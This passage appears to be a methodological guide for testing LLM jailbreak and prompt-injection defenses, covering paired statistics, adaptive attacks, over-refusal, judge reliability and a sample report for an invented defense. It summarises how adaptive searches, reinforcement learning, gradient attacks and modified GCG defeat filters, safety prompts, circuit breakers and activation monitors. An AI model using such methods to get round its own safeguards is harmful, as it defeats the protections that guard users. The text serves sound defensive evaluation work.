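The claim should name the model and the attacker, as in "on Llama 3.1 8B, this defense lowers the success rate of attackers who know about it". If the claim includes any other model, the researcher needs to plan now to test more models.

Before seeing any results, the researcher should also fix the requests, the attacks, the number of tries, the judge and the rule for counting a success. Niloy and Rahaman disclose that they decided to count partly harmful answers as successes after seeing the judge's labels. This decision raised the average ASR across their seven models from 2.6% to 29.1%.

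It also helps to develop the defense on one set of requests and test it on another. If a researcher rewrites a defense until it handles a set of requests well, results on those requests will overstate how well it works on others. A researcher could use 50 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests to develop the defense and the other 150 to test it.

### Measure the undefended baseline

The researcher should test the undefended model on the plain requests first and then on the attacks. If an attack almost never or almost always works, they should adjust the attack or the number of tries before adding the defense.

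If the attacker gets many tries, the tries also need to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that one of its attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model running at a temperature of 0. The 100 answers were nearly identical, so the attacker effectively had only one try. Nobody could have noticed this by reading individual answers. The paper reran everything at a higher temperature and recommends reporting the share of distinct answers to each request.

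Researchers should save every answer in full, along with the exact model version, software version, random seed and temperature. Niloy and Rahaman stored only the first 500 characters of each answer, so when they later used a better judge, they couldn't determine whether a model that began with warnings went on to comply.

### Run the same requests with and without the defense

The runs with and without the defense should use the same requests, settings and number of tries. The number of tries can determine whether the defense appears to have an effect. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases each prompt several times and takes a vote, on Llama 3.1 8B. The defense cut the success rate of a single try from 50% to 33%, but an attacker with 100 tries still succeeded on 93 of 100 requests, compared with 95 without it. Reporting both the single-try and 100-try results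 makes this difference visible.

Small tests can also produce differences by chance. In Niloy and Rahaman's test of paraphrasing on Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded on 10 of 20 prompts without the defense and 12 of 20 with it. If we treat the two runs as independent, the change in ASR is

$$10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{50\times50}{20}+\frac{60\times40}{20}}\approx 10\pm31\ \text{points}.$$

The defense's effect on the ASR may therefore be anywhere from a 21-point drop to a 41-point rise. On Llama 3.1 8B, where successes fell from 9 to 1, the same formula gives a drop of 16 to 64 points. The defense's effects on the two models differ by 50 points, give or take 39, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The judge's errors are a bigger worry, because the judge counted many of Llama's refusals as successes.

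A paired comparison is usually more precise, because it uses the fact that both runs have the same requests. Some requests are easy to jailbreak and others are hard, with or without the defense, and pairing removes much of this variation. Let *s* be the number of requests on which the attack succeeds only without the defense, and *r* the number on which it succeeds only with the defense. With *n* requests, the effect and its standard error are

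$$\Delta=\frac{s-r}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{s+r-\frac{(s-r)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a defense reduces the number of successful attacks from 60 to 50 out of 100. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the reduction of −4 to 24 percentage points, which includes zero. But if the defense stopped 12 attacks and 2 others succeeded only with it in place, pairing the results by attack gives an interval of 3 to 17 points.

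McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, uses only the requests whose outcome changed. It gives the probability that fair coin flips would split those requests at least as unevenly. For a split of 12 to 2, that probability is about 1%. In one comparison in *Depth, Not Breadth*, one attack broke 16 requests and another broke 13. Ten requests broke only under the first attack and 7 only under the second, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 63% of the time.

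Niloy and Rahaman give only the totals for paraphrasing, so readers can't match the results prompt by prompt. But no matching would have made the change on Mistral statistically significant. Even if only two prompts had changed, both for the worse, two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time.

A result of zero also needs an interval. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent requests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so 0 out of 100 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses a stricter convention, which gives upper bounds of 3.6% for 0 successes and 8.5% for 3. These bounds account only for chance in the choice of requests, not for the higher success rate a better attack might achieve.

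Small counts can also change when someone repeats the whole run. The same researchers repeated their strongest attack on SAGE with a new random seed and different hardware, and the number of broken requests on Gemma 2 9B fell from 15 to 8.

### Attack the defense adaptively

A defense can look far stronger than it is when the attack used to test it ignores how it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

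The adaptive attacks were of four kinds: search by a language model that learns from failed attempts, reinforcement learning that trains the attacker, optimization with the target's gradients, and attacks written by people. Two of the twelve defenses are designed to stop jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, an optimized safety prompt, and on 100% against circuit breakers. The other ten defenses are mainly designed to stop prompt injection, so their exact numbers may not carry over to jailbreaks.

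For seven of those ten, Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with an adaptive search on the same four models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of that Llama model retrained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attack was a template supplied with AgentDojo, the benchmark for AI agents. The adaptive search had up to 800 tries per task. The table shows the lowest and highest ASR across the four models.

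| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0–35% | 75–100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 0–33% | 56–90% |
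| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0–23% | 71–95% |

Across the 28 combinations of defense and model, switching from the fixed attack to the search raised the ASR by 72 points on average and by at least 47 in every case. Under the search, the gap between the most and least vulnerable model averaged 29 points per defense. A weak attack would therefore have misled a researcher more than an unlucky choice of model. For example, PIGuard failed against the search on all four models, but a researcher who used only the fixed attack would have measured an ASR of 0% or 1% on each, which looks like strong evidence that the defense works.

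Spotlighting's effect still depended on the model. Under the search, it lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% on Gemini and on the ordinary Llama. With about 80 tasks per model, chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

The search results also understate the benefit of the defenses, because an attacker with 800 tries can overcome a partial defense. PIGuard raised the typical number of tries a successful attack needed on Gemini from 13 to 46. That won't stop a determined attacker but may discourage a casual one, which is a reason to report how many tries an attack took as well as whether it eventually worked.

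Knowing how the defense works helps the attacker too. Against Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given its description and code succeeded 95% of the time.

One failed adaptive attack isn't enough to show that a defense is strong. JBShield's developers, whose defense looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's activations, tried a version of GCG modified to evade it and reported a 0% ASR on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tried three successive modifications and reached an ASR of up to 53.4% on the same model.

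If the defense is a filter, the attacker should see whether it blocked each prompt. If the defense is a safety instruction, the attacking model should get the instruction's text. If the defense involves retraining the model, the researcher should run the attack again on the retrained model instead of reusing old prompts. The attack should continue until more tries stop helping. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches leveled off after 100 to 200 tries, but on GPT-5 Mini with MELON, about half of the successful searches needed 110 or more.

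Nasr and colleagues also recommend that researchers try to break their own defense by hand. In a competition they ran, more than 500 participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios where a comparison with automated search was possible, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A single researcher can't match 500 people, but whoever designed a defense usually has a good idea of where it is weak.

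However, success rates from such competitions are a poor measure of a defense's effect. With the Protect AI filter, the share of successful attempts on one Gemini model rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. The filter is very unlikely to have made the attack easier. Competitors chose which prompts to submit and how often, so the defended and undefended runs didn't get the same attacks.

### Measure over-refusal and lost usefulness

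The test also needs harmless requests. Some should resemble attacks on the surface, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Others should be ordinary tasks that show whether the model still gives good answers. The researcher should give both sets to the defended and undefended models so the results can be paired.

Of the filters in the table, PIGuard resisted the search attack best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left that share at 72% but barely hindered the attacker. If a researcher reported only the ASRs, PIGuard would look like clearly the best filter.

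Ten harmless prompts are too few to measure over-refusal reliably. Niloy and Rahaman's paraphrasing defense blocked none of ten, but by the same calculation as before, the true rate of blocking harmless prompts could be as high as 26%. They didn't measure over-refusal for the self-reminder, which reduced ASR the most on average in their tests.

A defense that refuses requests at random is a useful baseline. If an attacker with one try succeeds 60% of the time, refusing a third of all requests at random lowers the ASR by 20 points, to 40%, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A real defense should lower the ASR much more at the same rate of over-refusal.

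### Check the judge

*Depth, Not Breadth* had two judges score the same 310,000 answers. One asked whether the answer carried out the harmful request, and the other was a safety classifier. They agreed on 87.6% of the answers, which sounds reassuring, but the median Cohen's κ was only 0.409. Cohen's κ measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

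Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If each judge flagged a random 12% of answers as harmful, they would still agree on 79% of the answers, because both would label most of them safe. Agreement of 87.6% would then mean a κ of about 0.41.

If two judges disagree on 12% of answers, a small difference between two defended models can reverse depending on which judge scores them. In an invented example, both judges score 100 answers from each model and agree on 88 for each.

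| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to judge 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Harmful according to judge 1 only | 3 | 9 |
| Harmful according to judge 2 only | 9 | 3 |
| Harmful according to judge 2 | 31 | 24 |

Defense A is 5 points better than the other defense according to judge 1 and 7 points worse according to judge 2. The two judges would rank the defenses in the same order if their disagreements were spread the same way across both defenses, but this isn't guaranteed.

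Niloy and Rahaman had a similar problem. With their keyword judge, the attack success rate was 40.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% on Llama 3 8B. When a language model judged the same test, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. A reader who saw only the keyword results might have concluded that Meta's safety training had gotten much worse between the two versions.

Adding more automated judges doesn't reliably correct one judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset, and on some requests nearly all of them agreed with each other but disagreed with the people.

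These results make judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. The sample included only answers that one judge had already labeled harmful, so it left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper about another defense, three people labeled 50 randomly chosen answers for each type of attack, and the best of several judges had an agreement score of 0.983 with the people's majority vote. Random samples probably contain many easy cases, so the difficult ones may matter more than this score suggests.

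A good check samples flagged and unflagged answers separately, from both the defended and the undefended run. Fifty from each of these four groups makes 200 answers, which two people can label in a few days. Luo and Han compared four judges with human labels, with and without defenses, and the HarmBench judge did best in both settings. Checking the defended run is especially important for circuit breakers, which can make a model produce nonsense unlike the answers a judge usually labels.

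A judge might flag 40 of 100 answers as harmful in the undefended run and 20 of 100 in the defended run. If people confirm 90% of the flagged answers from the undefended run but only 60% from the defended run, the number of truly harmful answers falls from about 36 to about 12. The defense effect would then be 24 points instead of 20, before correcting for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Attacks with many tries can look more successful than they are, because each harmless answer is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag one as harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that seemed most successful became the least successful after correcting for such errors. One solution is to collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has a 22% chance of being truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent,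 there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. The real chance is likely lower, because the judge's errors on a single request are probably related.

### Add models if the claim needs them

Testing a second model of similar size from another family shows whether the defense depends on how one developer trained its model. If the second model is instead a larger one from the same family, the test shows whether the effect changes with size, or with the capability that usually comes with it.

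The larger model should also be from the same generation as the smaller one, so Llama 3.1 70B would be a better comparison for Llama 3.1 8B than Llama 3.3 70B, which *Depth, Not Breadth* used.

| Claim | What to pay for first |
|---|---|
| The defense can be broken | A stronger attack on the same model |
| Defense A beats defense B on this model | More requests, and an adaptive attack on each defense |
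| The defense works on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | A second family, then a third |
| The effect holds at larger sizes | A larger model of the same family and generation |
| The defense protects a particular frontier model | That frontier model, if the defense can run on it |

Suppose a defense has an effect of 30 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 28 on Qwen2.5 7B, and only 5 on Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller effect on the 70B model is probably due to its size or capability, provided that it was about as easy to attack as the others without the defense. If the effect is instead 5 points on Qwen and 28 on the larger Llama, the defense probably depends on something in Meta's training. Three models are too few for either pattern to prove a general trend.

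Testing a second small model costs about as much as testing the first, while testing a 70-billion-parameter model costs far more, so the larger model is poor value for a claim about small open models. If the claim is about a frontier model and the defense is a prompt or a separate filter, the researcher can often test the frontier model through its developer's API, where the terms of service allow it. If the defense needs access to the model's weights, an outside researcher can test the largest open model they can afford and limit the claim to that model.

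### A sample report

Restate is an invented defense that uses the system prompt to tell the model to put each request into plain words and refuse if the plain version is harmful. A report of a test on one model could read as follows.

> We tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether Restate lowers the success rate of attackers who know about it. We wrote the instruction using 50 of HarmBench's standard requests and tested it on the other 150. We fixed the attacks, judge and scoring rule before the first run. The model ran at temperature 0, and without a jailbreak it answered 3 of the 150 requests. The fixed attack used one published jailbreak prompt per request. In the search attack, a language model rewrote each request up to 200 times and chose its best prompt, and we scored the target's single answer to that prompt. We ran the search separately against the undefended model, against Restate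 with an attacker that wasn't told about it, and against Restate with an attacker that had its full text.

| Attack | Successes without Restate | Successes with Restate | Attacks stopped | New successes | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 93 | 6 | 88 | 1 | 58 (50 to 66) |
| Search, attacker not told | 108 | 45 | 68 | 5 | 42 (33 to 51) |
| Search, attacker told | 108 | 75 | 39 | 6 | 22 (14 to 30) |

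> On 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 12 to 35, an increase of 9 percentage points (5 to 13). On 500 general knowledge questions, correct answers fell from 340 to 330, a change of −2 points (−5 to +1). The HarmBench judge scored all the attacks. Two of us also labeled all 300 answers from the undefended search and the search adapted to Restate, without knowing which run each answer came from. We agreed with the judge on 93% of the undefended answers and 90% of the defended ones. By our labels, successes fell from 102 to 70, a drop of 21 points. We tested one model and scored one answer per request, so an attacker who can draw many answers at a higher temperature may do better. We have released the code, prompts, model and software versions, random seeds and labels.

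The researchers might be tempted to conclude:

> Restate stops 94% of jailbreaks with almost no loss of usefulness. Since robustness does not depend on model size, Restate should protect larger models too.

The 94% comes from the fixed prompts, the weakest attack in the table. "Almost no loss of usefulness" is roughly true of the knowledge questions, but the model refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as before. The claim about larger models relies on studies of undefended models, which don't show how much Restate would add. A better conclusion would be:

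> Against an attacker who knew about the defense, Restate lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 72% to 50%, a drop of 22 points (95% interval 14 to 30). It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 14%. We have not tested other models, and the effect on them could be much larger or smaller because Restate relies on the model's own judgment.

If these researchers can test one more model, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B would be a better choice than a larger Llama. SAGE also relies on the target model's judgment, and its effect differed widely across the small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.
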